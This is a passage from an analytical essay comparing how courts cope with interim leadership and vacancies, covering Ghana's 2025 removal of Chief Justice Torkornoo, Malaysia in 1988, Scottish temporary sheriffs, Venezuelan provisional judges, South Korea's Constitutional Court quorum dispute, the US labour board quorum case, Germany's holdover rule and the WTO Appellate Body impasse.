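A presidential suspension fixes both dates, but it also lets the President create the gap. He must first find, in consultation with the Council of State, an advisory body, that a petition against the chief justice shows a *prima facie* case, meaning one serious enough to investigate. The Supreme Court of Ghana added this step in *Frank Agyei Twum v. Attorney-General* (2006) to protect the office from frivolous petitions, because the constitution's text does not require it for a chief justice.

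The law professor Maame Mensa-Bonsu argues in *Of Constitutional Firsts and Troubled Judicial Waters in Ghana* (2025) that this protection backfired. In her view, the investigating committee used to decide whether the accusations were serious enough to justify removal, and the 2006 ruling gave that decision to the President. Her argument has merit, although without any screening, a single petition from anybody would have forced an inquiry.

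### Who chose the judges

The 2006 case also dealt with the choice of judges. A lawyer had petitioned for the removal of the then chief justice, and a citizen sued to stop the process. The lawyer objected to the chief justice choosing the panel for that lawsuit, although the chief justice did not sit on it. The Supreme Court of Ghana rejected the objection because nobody else could lawfully choose the panel while the chief justice was in office. It also regarded choosing a panel as administrative work, to which the rule against judging one's own cause does not apply. Justice Date-Bah added that judges are not "malleable clay in the hands of the Chief Justice".

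In 2025 Baffoe-Bonnie, Ghana's acting chief justice, led the Supreme Court panel hearing a suit to halt the removal of Chief Justice Torkornoo. Vincent Assafuah, an opposition member of parliament, brought the suit, and Godfred Dame, a former attorney general, represented him. According to The Law Platform's *You have an interest in the matter recuse yourself*, Dame argued that chief justices never put themselves on the panel in a dispute over their own position. He also said that the acting chief justice stood to benefit. Oyerepa FM's *Baffoe-Bonnie leads injunction suit against Torkornoo's removal at Supreme Court* reports that the deputy attorney general called this a misconception. The panel conferred briefly and unanimously overruled the objection.

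The 2006 reasoning supports Baffoe-Bonnie choosing the panel better than it supports him sitting on it. A judge may act out of necessity when nobody else can, but another justice could have taken his place on the panel. The constitution lets the most senior justice present preside when the chief justice is absent. Voting on a case is also plainly judicial work.

On 6 May the panel refused to halt the process by three votes to two, with Justices Henrietta Mensa-Bonsu and Ernest Gaewu dissenting, according to My Republic Online. Baffoe-Bonnie must therefore have been in the majority, and the opposite vote from him would have reversed the result. A replacement might have voted the same way he did.

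The Supreme Court of Ghana issued two more refusals that month. CenCES, a civil society group, lost by four votes to one, with Justice Yaw Asare Darko dissenting (The Ghana Report, *Supreme Court dismisses case challenging Chief Justice's removal*). The court unanimously refused Torkornoo's own application, which it counted as the fifth attempt to obtain such an order (*Her Ladyship Justice Gertrude v. The Attorney-General and 4 Ors*, 2025). The table also includes the final judgments of July 2026, and the record of *CENCES v. The A.G & 2 Ors* (2026) lists the panel.

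| Date | Judges | Vote against the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2025 | Baffoe-Bonnie, Amadu, Kulendi, Mensa-Bonsu, Gaewu | 3–2 |
| 21 May 2025 | Baffoe-Bonnie, Amadu, Kulendi, Kwofie, Asare Darko | 4–1 |
| 28 May 2025 | Baffoe-Bonnie, Amadu, Kulendi, Kwofie, Adjei-Frimpong | 5–0 |
| 2 July 2026 | Amadu, Kulendi, Kwofie, Dzamefe, Adjei, Suurbaareh, Amaleboba | 7–0 |

None of the three dissenters sat on a later panel in the table. This may be innocent, since panels change, judges have other cases, and two justices were unavailable because they sat on the committee investigating Torkornoo. She complained that one of the two, Samuel Adibu-Asiedu, had already sat on a panel hearing a challenge to the process. But the pattern looks bad when the person who chooses the panels also has a stake in the result. A lottery, like the one that picks most of the Camerlengo's assistants, would have removed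 the suspicion with almost no trouble.

### The appointment of a successor

The committee, chaired by another Supreme Court judge, Gabriel Pwamang, reported on one of the three petitions on 1 September. It found that Torkornoo had misused public money, mainly on travel involving her family. Article 146(9) obliges the President to follow the committee's recommendation, and he removed her within hours, according to *Removal of Chief Justice Gertrude Torkornoo* (Danso, 2025). Three weeks later he nominated Baffoe-Bonnie.

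By then Torkornoo had asked the High Court to review her removal. Her lawyers also tried to stop Parliament from vetting the nominee, MyJoyOnline reported. Nii Ayikoi Otoo, a former attorney general, urged the government and Parliament to wait for the courts. Kwaku Ansa-Asare, who once ran the Ghana School of Law, thought that the constitutional process was over and that her challenge had no legal weight.

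Parliament went ahead, and Baffoe-Bonnie took the oath. Two days later, the Community Court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, refused Torkornoo's request for interim protection. Mensah explains in *March 2025 Review* that Torkornoo had filed the request months after her suspension, which weakened her claim of urgency.

Waiting for the lawsuits would have left Ghana with an acting chief justice for at least another ten months. But filling the post made a later victory for Torkornoo much harder to carry out. On 6 May, in *Vincent Ekow Assafuah vs. The Attorney General* (2025), the Supreme Court of Ghana had refused to halt the process, reasoning that if the plaintiff eventually won, a declaration would nullify what the President had done and restore the situation before the petitions. By the time the court decided the main case, on 2 July 2026, Baffoe-Bonnie had been Chief Justice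 for more than seven months, so the judges would have had to unseat the head of their own court to restore that situation.

The Supreme Court dismissed all the suits over the process for Torkornoo's removal. It held that a chief justice has a right to a hearing before the committee, but not during the President's earlier screening. Assafuah had tried to withdraw his case as moot, but the judges refused because a constitutional action belongs to the public, according to MyJoyOnline's *The Law 101*. The judges agreed that clearer removal rules would be better but left these to Parliament or a constitutional amendment, Arthur (2026) writes in *Why the Supreme Court upheld process for Torkornoo’s removal*.

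Baffoe-Bonnie did not sit this time. But four of the seven judges were among Mahama's 2025 nominees, who are listed in Ghana News Agency's *Supreme Court nominee admits “constitutional lacuna”* (2025). The other three had already voted against halting the process. Refusing a temporary order does not decide the case, and new judges in other countries also hear cases about the president who nominated them. Even so, none of the judges who dissented in 2025 took part.

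The ECOWAS court's judgment is therefore a useful check, because its judges do not work under Ghana's chief justice. On 24 June 2026 the court rejected all seven of Torkornoo's claims and reached the same conclusion about the hearing, according to Graphic Online's *ECOWAS Court dismisses Torkornoo’s human rights claims against Ghana*. It found that she had in any case seen and answered the petitions before the President completed his screening. It declined to review whether the committee's findings against her were correct.

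### The government's case and the critics'

The government argues that it followed Article 146 throughout and that the President had no discretion once the committee reported. Baffoe-Bonnie became acting chief justice under the seniority rule, not by Mahama's choice. BusinessGhana's *Justice Baffoe Bonnie to act as CJ* notes that he had joined the Supreme Court in 2008 under President Kufuor. Kufuor came from the party now in opposition, which makes it harder to present Baffoe-Bonnie as a Mahama loyalist. Mensa-Bonsu thinks the removal was "undoubtedly" political but that the President's conduct was unobjectionable, since much of public life has political motives.

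International IDEA's *Chief Justice suspended amid political controversy* reports that the opposition called the suspension a "judicial coup" and the Ghana Bar Association called it unconstitutional. Sophia Akuffo, a former chief justice who had presided over the 2006 case, said the allegations were not grave enough to justify removal. Critics fear that each new government will now remove the chief justice it inherits. Adom Online's *Torkornoo’s removal* quotes a lawyer, Mr Adofo, who objected more narrowly that Baffoe-Bonnie was benefiting from the acting post, put himself on the panel and ruled against Torkornoo.

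The government has the better argument about the text of Article 146, but it has no good answer to Adofo. A ruling for Torkornoo could have ended Baffoe-Bonnie's time as acting chief, and he was judging a decision by the President, who would nominate the next chief justice. There is no evidence that either fact influenced his vote. He could have avoided the question by staying off the panel, as he did in 2026.

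### Malaysia's acting Lord President in 1988

In Malaysia the acting head of the judiciary took part in removing his predecessor. Salleh Abas, the Lord President (then the title of the country's chief justice), wrote to the king in March 1988 to complain about Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad's attacks on judges. The king suspended him in May, on the government's advice. Abdul Hamid Omar, the next judge in rank, became acting Lord President and chaired the tribunal that recommended Salleh's removal. Salleh lost his post in August, and Abdul Hamid took it permanently in November.

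Abdul Hamid's defenders could point out that the constitution required the highest-ranking member of such a tribunal to preside, but it did not require anyone to make him a member. Salleh refused to appear before the tribunal, partly because of its composition.

The acting Lord President also controlled the court's calendar. Salleh had scheduled a June hearing before nine judges for an appeal about the leadership of UMNO, the ruling party. Abdul Hamid postponed the hearing, and a smaller bench dismissed the appeal in August.

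On 2 July five Supreme Court judges met at short notice and ordered the tribunal not to send its report to the king for the time being. Within days the king suspended all five. The accusations against them included holding the hearing without the approval of the acting Lord President, whom they were trying to check. A second tribunal led to the removal of two of them, Wan Suleiman Pawan Teh and George Seah, while the other three returned to work.

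Ghana avoided the worst of this because someone other than the acting chief chaired the committee, and the judges who wanted to halt the process were outvoted. But in both countries, the acting chief presided over proceedings that could have restored the incumbent, and was then appointed to the post. Twenty years later, the Malaysian government paid the judges or their families. A panel of Malaysian and foreign lawyers concluded in 2008 that Salleh's removal had been unjustified, long after he could have returned to the bench.

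### Temporary sheriffs in Scotland

Baffoe-Bonnie would have remained a Supreme Court judge even if he had lost his post as acting chief justice. But a temporary judge may have no permanent seat to return to and may need the government's approval to keep working.

Scotland relied heavily on temporary judges in the 1990s. Sheriffs hear most of its criminal trials, and more than a hundred temporary sheriffs, usually practising lawyers, did about a quarter of the sheriff courts' work. They held one-year appointments, which ministers could recall at any time. The Lord Advocate, who headed the prosecution service and sat in the Scottish government, had a large influence on appointments and renewals. In 1999 two accused men, Hugh Starrs and James Chalmers, argued that a temporary sheriff at Linlithgow was not the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights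 guarantees.

Scotland's highest criminal court agreed with them that November, in *Starrs v Ruxton*. Its three judges found no sign that ministers had acted in bad faith or interfered in a case. The Crown said that ministers normally renewed appointments and would not drop a sheriff for an improper reason. But this was only a practice, and the sheriff had no legal protection if ministers abandoned it. Many temporary sheriffs also hoped for permanent posts, so the annual term worked rather like probation. Lord Reed reasoned that a judge's hopes and fears about how the government might treat him can threaten his independence, even if he is unaware of their influence.

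Ghana's 2006 ruling relied on the judicial oath to keep judges independent. The Scottish judges did not doubt anyone's oath, but they wanted a guarantee that did not depend on character. The Scottish approach seems better for an interim authority, because people usually cannot tell whether a judge agreed with the government out of conviction or in hope of promotion.

After the judgment, the government stopped using temporary sheriffs almost at once. Legislation in 2000 replaced them with part-time sheriffs on five-year terms, which ministers normally had to renew and only a tribunal could cut short. In *Millar v Dickson* (2001), the Privy Council, then the final court for such questions, also overturned some earlier convictions by temporary sheriffs, even though the defendants had not objected at the time. A tenure rule that saves money during a gap can therefore lead courts to overturn decisions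 that everybody had treated as settled.

The Scottish courts objected to some temporary judges, but in *Clancy v Caird* (2000) they accepted one in a civil case who had a three-year appointment that ministers could not end early.

### Provisional judges in Venezuela

Venezuela began to overhaul its judiciary in 1999 and filled most posts with provisional judges, who were supposed to serve until public competitions produced permanent ones. In 2002 a disciplinary commission dismissed María Cristina Reverón Trujillo, a provisional criminal judge in Caracas. The country's highest court annulled the dismissal in 2004 but refused to reinstate her because she had been only provisional.

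In *Reverón Trujillo v. Venezuela* (2009), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled for a dismissed provisional judge and held that a state cannot dismiss provisional judges at will. A provisional appointment should be exceptional and should last until a condition set in advance is met, such as the end of a fixed term or the arrival of a permanent judge chosen by competition. Until then, the provisional judge needs the same kind of protection against arbitrary dismissal as a permanent one.

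In *Chocrón Chocrón v. Venezuela* (2011), the Inter-American Court held that a temporary judge should have received reasons for her removal and a chance to defend herself. A commission of Venezuela's highest court had cancelled Mercedes Chocrón Chocrón's appointment after about three months because of "observations" from the court's members, which she was never shown. The threat to her independence came from senior judges rather than a minister, so giving the judiciary control of temporary appointments may not be enough to protect temporary judges' independence. An acting chief justice with that control could remove any temporary judge who disagreed with him.

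Provisional judges who are protected from dismissal can stay indefinitely if the condition that ends their service is never met. Venezuela stopped holding regular competitions for permanent judgeships, and provisional judges stayed for years. An interim appointment therefore needs an end date as well as protection from dismissal, or it becomes a permanent post filled without a proper selection.

The same applies to an acting chief justice. Article 144(6) of Ghana's constitution ends his role when the incumbent returns or a successor takes over, and he keeps his ordinary seat either way. That protects him fairly well against being punished for a ruling, but it doesn't stop him from hoping to be rewarded for one.

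### Automatic or discretionary selection

A seniority rule fills the post within hours, and nobody can bargain over it. It also stops a president from picking the most obliging judge on the court. But everybody knows who comes next, so a president who can suspend the chief justice can check who is second on the list and act only if that judge suits him. Automatic selection is therefore much safer after a death than after a suspension.

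A discretionary choice lets the appointing authority pass over a senior judge who is ill or involved in the dispute. But this discretion is no safeguard if the same person can suspend the chief and choose the replacement. The appointing authority may also be temporary, as in South Korea, where acting presidents had to decide whether to appoint judges. A lottery among all the judges would make the outcome unpredictable, though Tibet's lottery of 1934 produced a regent with little experience of government.

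Seniority seems the best default for choosing an acting chief justice, with a different rule for choosing who hears individual cases. In a dispute over the suspension, the panel could be drawn by lot from the judges who have not joined the investigating committee, and the most senior judge drawn could preside. The acting chief justice would keep running the courts but take no part in that case.

### Should an acting chief be able to succeed?

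A ban on acting chief justices taking the permanent post would remove the most obvious reward for pleasing the government. Abdul Hamid could not have become Lord President by chairing the tribunal, and nobody could have accused Baffoe-Bonnie of using his acting term to win the job. The ban would be much broader than canon 425, which excludes only a priest already chosen as the next bishop.

The best reason for letting an acting chief justice take the permanent post is that a ban would let a hostile government disqualify a candidate by making her act. Suppose the second most senior judge is independent, widely respected and the obvious next chief justice. Under a seniority rule, the President could suspend the current chief, which would force that judge to act and so bar her from the permanent post. She could avoid this only by refusing a duty the constitution gives her. The ban would also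 exclude experienced candidates after every ordinary death or retirement.

Acting service does not always lead to promotion. Modern Ghana's *Kpegah acts as Chief Justice* reports that Justice Kpegah once performed the chief justice's functions under the same article. He never became chief justice. The expectation of promotion is stronger where the President has removed one chief justice and needs another quickly.

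A narrower rule could leave the acting chief eligible but bar him from investigating the incumbent, judging the suspension or choosing the judges who do. This would have disqualified Abdul Hamid from the tribunal in 1988 and Baffoe-Bonnie from the three panels of May 2025, while leaving both men a fair chance at promotion. It would not stop an acting chief from trying to please the President in unrelated cases. Another rule could require the President to choose from a shortlist drawn up by somebody else, but a small legal profession may have few people independent of both the President and the acting chief.

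## South Korea's Constitutional Court below its quorum

South Korea's Constitutional Court has the final word on what the constitution means, and only it can remove a president whom parliament has impeached. In October 2024 three of its nine seats were about to become vacant, which would have left it with too few justices to hear any case. The justices suspended the quorum rule so that the court could keep working. Two months later the six remaining justices were trying the president, while the officials standing in for him controlled appointments to the vacant seats.

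### Why an empty seat helps the accused

The president formally appoints all nine justices but chooses only three. The National Assembly elects three, and the head of the Supreme Court, a separate court that hears ordinary appeals, picks the other three. The Constitutional Court Act requires at least seven justices to hear a case, and the constitution requires six votes to remove an impeached official, no matter how many seats are empty (Won 2025, *Constitutional Court Appointments and Acting Presidents in South Korea*).

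| Justices sitting | Result if one dissents | Dissents needed to prevent removal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5–1, no removal | 1 |
| 8 | 7–1, removal | 3 |
| 9 | 8–1, removal | 4 |

An empty seat therefore has the same effect as a vote for the accused. The court also needs six votes to strike down a law, so a majority can fall short even on a full bench. The newspaper Segye Ilbo described a recent case in which a law survived although five of the nine justices objected to it. The law gives law graduates five years to pass the bar exam, with no extension for pregnancy or childbirth.

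### The order of 14 October 2024

Lee Jin-sook chaired the Korea Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting. The Assembly impeached her in August 2024, within days of her appointment, which suspended her from her duties until the court ruled. Three justices' terms were due to end on 17 October, and the Assembly had not elected their successors. On 10 October Lee asked the court to suspend the seven-justice rule, which would leave her waiting indefinitely for a trial.

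All nine justices agreed four days later. The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Grants Injunction in Favor of Broadcasting Commissioner Lee Jin-sook* (2024) reports that their main reason was Lee's right to a prompt trial. They observed that the law provided no substitutes, even though justices' terms end on dates known in advance. They also compared two possible mistakes. If they suspended the rule and later found it valid, six justices would have heard some evidence early, and they could still wait for new colleagues before deciding. If they kept the rule and later found it unconstitutional, no judgment could make up for the months Lee had lost.

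The order applied only to seats left vacant by expired terms, and it was to last until the court decided Lee's full complaint against the rule. It did not change the constitution's requirement of six votes.

The opposition Democratic Party, which controlled the Assembly, complained that the court had come close to making law, according to the legal newspaper Hanguk Beomnyul Ilbo (2024). The governing People Power Party said the order had narrowly saved the court from paralysis, blamed the Democrats for the empty seats, and pointed to 1,215 undecided cases. By the end of the year, the Democrats were demanding that the seats be filled, and the government was refusing to fill them.

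### Acting presidents who would not appoint

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo became acting president. On 26 December, the day before the first preparatory hearing in Yoon's trial, the Assembly elected three justices: Chung Kye-sun, Cho Han-chang and Ma Eun-hyeok. Han said he would not appoint them until the parties agreed on them.

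Suspending the quorum rule allowed the trial to begin, but Yoon could be removed only if all six justices voted against him. The justices had not settled whether a bench of six could issue a judgment. The Korea Times' *Constitutional Court faces increasing burden amid series of impeachment trials* reports that the court had said only that it could postpone a decision if the six were divided. A single dissent might therefore have led to a long delay rather than an acquittal.

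The Assembly impeached Han on 27 December. Choi Sang-mok, the finance minister, took over as acting president and appointed Chung and Cho. He did not appoint Ma, again because the parties had not agreed, and the Assembly sued.

On 27 February 2025 the eight sitting justices ruled unanimously that Choi had violated the Assembly's power to help form the court. According to Hanguk Beomnyul Ilbo (2025), they reasoned that the Assembly's right to elect justices is independent of the president, who cannot pick and choose among the people it elects. He may ask it to vote again only if a candidate lacks the legal qualifications or the election broke the law. Otherwise he must appoint them, and an acting president has the same duty. The court accepted that, by custom, the majority party did not choose all three justices alone, but it found no custom that required every party to approve each candidate.

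The court refused to declare Ma a justice or to order his immediate appointment, because it found no law allowing it to do more than declare a violation. The Constitutional Court Act obliged Choi to act on the ruling, but he never did. Ma's seat stayed empty for almost six more weeks.

Han returned as acting president on 24 March, when the court dismissed his impeachment. Five of the eight justices thought he had acted unlawfully in refusing to appoint the three nominees, who included Chung and Cho, but only Chung voted to remove him. Kukmin Ilbo, a Seoul daily, reports that the other four gave weight to Choi's later appointment of two justices, which had partly repaired the damage. Justice Kim Bok-hyeong accepted that Han had a duty to appoint but not that he had to do so immediately. Two justices, including Cho, would have rejected the case outright.

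On 4 April the court removed Yoon by eight votes to none. All six justices who had been sitting in December voted to remove him, so a bench of six might have reached the same result. But nobody could have known that when Han refused to make the appointments.

### Filling a seat and choosing who sits in it

Two of the three seats filled by the president were due to fall vacant on 18 April. On 8 April Han finally appointed Ma and nominated Lee Wan-kyu, the minister for government legislation, and Ham Sang-hoon, a senior judge, for the two presidential seats. Voters were to elect a new president on 3 June. Lee was an old friend of Yoon, and police were investigating him over the martial law affair.

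Kim Jeong-hwan, a lawyer with a case about martial law pending before the court, challenged the nominations, and on 16 April the nine justices unanimously suspended them. According to Hanguk Beomnyul Ilbo's report on the order (2025), the justices reasoned that the constitution guarantees everyone a trial by lawfully appointed judges, and that it was uncertain whether an acting president could choose a justice. They also noted that Han could complete the appointments after a set period even if the Assembly held no hearing. Once the two nominees were on the bench, Kim might have no way to challenge them or to reopen a decision they had taken part in.

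The justices again compared the possible mistakes. If they wrongly suspended the nominations, seven justices could still hear cases and could postpone any that depended on the missing votes. If they wrongly let the nominations proceed, people could later question every judgment the two appointees had joined. Reopening those judgments would cause disorder, and leaving them in place would damage trust in the court.

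This reasoning depended on Ma's appointment, which meant the court would have seven members after 18 April rather than six. With only six, the justices could not have called the delay manageable so easily. Han had a duty to fill Ma's seat, and doing so made it easier for the court to stop him from filling the other two.

When the Assembly elects a justice, the acting president only completes a choice made by a body with its own mandate, and refusing would override that choice. But for the president's own seats, nobody has chosen yet. Han would have filled two of them for six-year terms, eight weeks before a presidential election. An acting president who wants to leave things as he found them should therefore appoint the justices the Assembly elects and leave the president's seats to his successor. South Korea had roughly followed this approach in 2017, when an acting president appointed the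 Chief Justice's candidate to the Constitutional Court but left a presidential seat empty.

Han correctly argued that the text of Article 71 of the constitution makes the prime minister act for an absent president and sets no limits on his powers. A complete ban on appointments by an acting president could also do harm if a president were ill for years, because the three seats the president fills would empty one by one. But an election was close and the court had seven justices without Han's nominees, so he had little need to choose anyone.

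The line is harder to draw when two offices share a choice. South Korea's president appoints Supreme Court justices, with the Assembly's consent, from candidates whom the Chief Justice recommends. In 2026 President Lee Jae-myung, elected in June 2025, sent one of two recommended candidates to the Assembly and asked for a replacement for the other. Kim (2026), a reporter for iNews24, writes that the People Power Party took the dispute to the Constitutional Court. A Democratic lawmaker argued that the final choice belongs to the president, although his party had denied Han any such choice in 2024. The positions may be consistent, since the Assembly elects its share of Constitutional Court justices, while the Chief Justice only recommends candidates for the Supreme Court.

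### The verdict on Han and the law he vetoed

President Lee withdrew Han's two nominations on 5 June 2025, the day after taking office. The court's order of 16 April dealt only with suspending them and did not settle whether an acting president can ever choose a justice.

On 17 April the Assembly had tried to settle it with a bill, which passed by 188 votes to 106. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Acting President Han vetoes Assembly's bill on Constitutional Court appointments* (2025), its main provisions barred an acting president from filling the president's three seats. Nominees of the Assembly or the Chief Justice would become justices automatically if the president did not act within seven days, and justices whose terms had ended would stay until their successors arrived. Han, whose powers as acting president the bill would have limited, vetoed it on 29 April.

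The Assembly did amend the Constitutional Court Act in February 2026, but on another subject. Verfassungsblog's *Bringing the Courts to the Constitution* (2026) explains that people can now ask the Constitutional Court to review other courts' judgments. This will probably bring the Court many more cases, so a future shortage of justices would affect more people.

On 30 November 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Han to three years in prison for dereliction of duty and abuse of power. It found that he had withheld the three appointments to stop cases about martial law, including any against himself, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s ex-PM Han Duck-soo gets 3 years’ jail*. It also found that he had nominated Lee and Ham to shape the bench in his favour. The judges acquitted him of some charges over the rushed vetting of the two nominees.

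In March 2025, the Constitutional Court had found no evidence that Han meant to disable it. The criminal court relied partly on meetings held on 4 December 2024, the day martial law ended. According to OhmyNews (2026), the criminal court found that officials and party leaders had agreed at those meetings on the need to prevent Yoon's impeachment.

The conviction is open to criticism. The criminal court admitted that no written rule or Supreme Court precedent expressly required an acting president to make these appointments, and the constitutional justices had disagreed about how soon Han had to act. The Assembly also suspended him one day after it elected the three nominees. His conduct after 24 March is harder to defend, because the Constitutional Court had explained the duty in its February ruling and he still waited fifteen days, until Yoon had lost office, to appoint Ma. Choi is charged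 over the same refusals, but his trial has been on hold since he asked for different judges in February 2026.

### Did the court rescue itself?

The Assembly wrote the seven-justice rule, and the court suspended it in a case where the court's ability to function was at stake. No higher court could correct the justices. They also controlled how long the suspension lasted, because they decided when to rule on Lee Jin-sook's full complaint. A court that can suspend an inconvenient quorum rule could in principle suspend other limits on its power.

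The best reply is that keeping the seven-justice rule would have let politicians close the court by doing nothing. The Assembly could have shut it for months by failing to agree on candidates, and an acting president could have kept it shut by refusing to appoint them. The rule exists to stop a small group from deciding the country's most important cases, and closing the court does not serve that purpose. The justices also kept the six-vote requirement, so the order made it no easier to convict anyone. Three of the nine justices who signed the order were leaving three days later and had little to gain from it.

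The timing also helped. If Lee had applied a week later, only six justices would have been left to decide whether six could hear a case, and their authority to decide that would itself have been in question.

Taiwan's Constitutional Court faced a similar problem. Seven of its fifteen justices left in October 2024, and the legislature rejected two sets of nominees. In January 2025, with only eight justices remaining, a new law took effect that required at least ten to take part in a decision and nine votes to strike down a law. Taiwan's Constitutional Court (2025) struck down the new law that December.

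Justice Tsai Tsai-chen (2025), who dissented in part, writes that the first problem was which voting rule applied to a decision about the voting rule. One view was that the court should borrow the new law's provisions for cases in which many justices step aside. The other was that a rule could not govern a challenge to itself. Only five justices took part in the judgment. The other three refused, saying that a bench of five had no authority to decide.

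The Korean order seems much easier to defend, because a full bench issued it unanimously under rules that nobody disputed. Its main weakness is that it had no end date. It also reduced the pressure to fill the seats, since politicians could leave three of them empty without closing the court.

### Nearly 600 decisions without authority

A US agency, the National Labor Relations Board, dealt with the same problem by reading its quorum rule generously. The board decides disputes between employers, workers and unions. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. At the end of 2007 it had four members, two of whom were about to leave. The four delegated the board's powers to a group of three, although one of the three would leave within days. By law, two members are a quorum of such a group, so the remaining two continued to act as the group. They decided nearly 600 cases in 27 months,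 but only those on which they agreed.

In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the board's two remaining members had lacked authority to act. Justice Stevens reasoned that the group had to keep three members for as long as it used the board's powers. The smaller quorum let two of them act when the third was absent or disqualified, but it did not make a two-member board lawful. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that Congress could hardly have wanted the board to shut down when two members could agree.

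Nearly a hundred of the decisions were still under challenge in the courts at the time. The board, which had regained its quorum a few months earlier, had to reconsider many of them, so some workers and employers who had waited years for a ruling had to wait again. The Korean justices spared litigants this uncertainty by changing the rule openly before anyone relied on it. But nobody could overrule the Korean order, whereas a higher court could reject the labour board's reading of the law.

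Lee Jin-sook's impeachment depended on a similar question. She and one colleague had made decisions for a commission with five seats, and the law required a majority of its members. Four justices thought two votes were enough because only two members were in office, while the other four thought the commission needed at least three members to act. The tie in January 2025 left the court two votes short of removing her, and she returned to work.

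### Judges who stay until someone replaces them

Germany tries to prevent the vacancy by keeping constitutional judges in office after their terms end until a successor takes over. Its Federal Constitutional Court has two chambers of eight judges each, who serve for twelve years or until they turn 68. Each house of parliament elects half of them. Judge Josef Christ reached the age limit in November 2024 but sat until the autumn of 2025 because the Bundestag, the lower house, had not elected a replacement.

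The holdover does not help when a judge dies or resigns. Each chamber needs six judges, and if it has too few for an urgent case, it borrows judges from the other chamber by lot. The Korean court had noted that it had no such arrangement.

For decades these rules were in an ordinary law, which a simple majority could repeal. In December 2024 the German parliament wrote the holdover, the number of judges and their terms into the constitution, so changing them now takes two thirds of both houses. Han had objected to the Korean bill partly on the ground that an ordinary law should not extend the six-year term fixed by the constitution. That objection would not apply to a holdover written into the constitution, as Germany's now is.

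The same amendment allows one house to elect a judge if the other fails to do so in time. The two-thirds majority needed to elect judges remains in ordinary law, so a simple majority can still lower that threshold if a minority blocks every candidate. A government that wanted to pack the court could also lower it.

A holdover also makes delay more comfortable, because parties that like the present judges can keep them by not electing anyone else. Bok Gi-wang, a Democratic lawmaker, proposed a Korean version that would expire after six months, according to Hanguk Beomnyul Ilbo. The limit would force a quicker decision, but the seat would still fall vacant if politicians missed the deadline.

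This assumes that people still trust the judge and that only the term has run out. If an interpreter is removed for being unfaithful to the founding text, a holdover would let someone just found unfit to interpret the text keep interpreting it. He could rule on challenges to his own removal or rush out decisions that his successor would struggle to undo. The removal would also take effect only once the electors agreed on a replacement, so a minority large enough to block every candidate could keep him in office indefinitely.

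German law therefore treats misconduct separately. The court can, by a two-thirds vote of its members, authorise the federal president to dismiss a judge for a gross breach of duty, and it can suspend the judge while the case is pending. The other fifteen judges can continue the court's work. An order with a single interpreter has nobody else to do that work, so it needs to choose his replacement before removing him.

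## The World Trade Organization without its Appellate Body

South Korea's constitutional judges kept their court open by suspending their own quorum rule, but the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has heard no appeals since December 2019. The United States has blocked all appointments to its empty seats. The Appellate Body is the highest adjudicator for the WTO's 166 members, which trade under a common set of treaties.

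When one WTO member accuses another of breaking the treaties, a panel formed for that dispute hears the case. Either side may then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. Its readings of the treaties were final in practice. Members can overrule a reading by adopting their own interpretation with a three-quarters majority, but they have never done so.

### One veto on every appointment

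All WTO members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, choose the Appellate Body's members by consensus for four-year terms, so a single objection can block a candidate. Like Tunisia's two-thirds threshold, the rule makes it hard to pack the bench, but it also lets one government empty it by objecting until every term has run out.

In *The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*, Okim and Akpamgbo (2025) trace the American objections to 2011, when the Obama administration refused a second term to Jennifer Hillman, an American. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, who had sat on many cases that went against the United States. A member who wanted a second term therefore needed the consent of every government they had ruled against. Scotland's temporary sheriffs faced a similar problem.

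The United States has blocked all appointments to the Appellate Body since 2017. Three of the body's members must hear each appeal, and in December 2019 the terms of two of the last three ended, leaving only one. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 WTO members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start choosing replacements, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

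Colombia pointed out that the treaty on dispute settlement obliges members to fill vacancies as they arise. Nobody can enforce that duty, because if a state sued the United States for refusing to fill them and won, the United States could appeal, and the appeal would have to wait for new Appellate Body members.

The WTO's general rules allow a vote when consensus fails, but the treaty on dispute settlement requires consensus for appointments to the Appellate Body. Some lawyers have argued for a vote anyway, but the members have not tried one. Each member may one day want to use the veto itself, and Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that members broadly want to keep consensus decision-making.

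### What the United States objected to

Under the treaty, WTO adjudicators may not add to or reduce WTO members' rights and obligations. The United States says the Appellate Body did this repeatedly, and in October 2026 it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. A report by Japan's trade ministry, METI, sets out five more specific American complaints: that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, let its own members finish cases after their terms had ended, gave opinions on issues that did not need deciding, reviewed the meaning of countries' domestic laws, and treated its own reports as precedent.

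Much of the substantive dispute is about anti-dumping duties, which a country may charge on imports sold below their normal price. Suppose a foreign company sells one machine in America for $10 less than at home and another for $10 more. On average, it has not dumped. American officials used to count the second sale as zero instead of offsetting it against the first, which produced an average dumping margin of $5. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this method, known as zeroing.

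The United States had a serious textual argument. The Anti-Dumping Agreement provides that if a clause has more than one permissible interpretation, a panel must accept a government's measure that rests on one of them. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis 2024) cites a 2007 ruling in which the Appellate Body found no room for this provision because it thought the rules allowed only one reading on zeroing. The Appellate Body never found more than one permissible reading in the zeroing cases.

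The complaint about delay is also well founded. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, reports that the Appellate Body last met its deadline in July 2014, before the United States began blocking all appointments, and that its last twenty appeals averaged 360 days.

Defenders of the Appellate Body reply that someone must decide what vague treaty language means, and that the losing state will often call the answer a new obligation. In October 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that restated the 90-day deadline and the other limits. The United States did not accept it, arguing that the existing rules already contained most of these limits and the Appellate Body had ignored them. Okim and Akpamgbo describe the United States as a sore loser that also uses its veto to deprive winning states of their victories.

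Even if the complaints are right, a veto on appointments is a poor remedy. It ends appeals in every dispute, including those unrelated to zeroing, and leaves in place the rulings the United States dislikes.

### Appealing into the void

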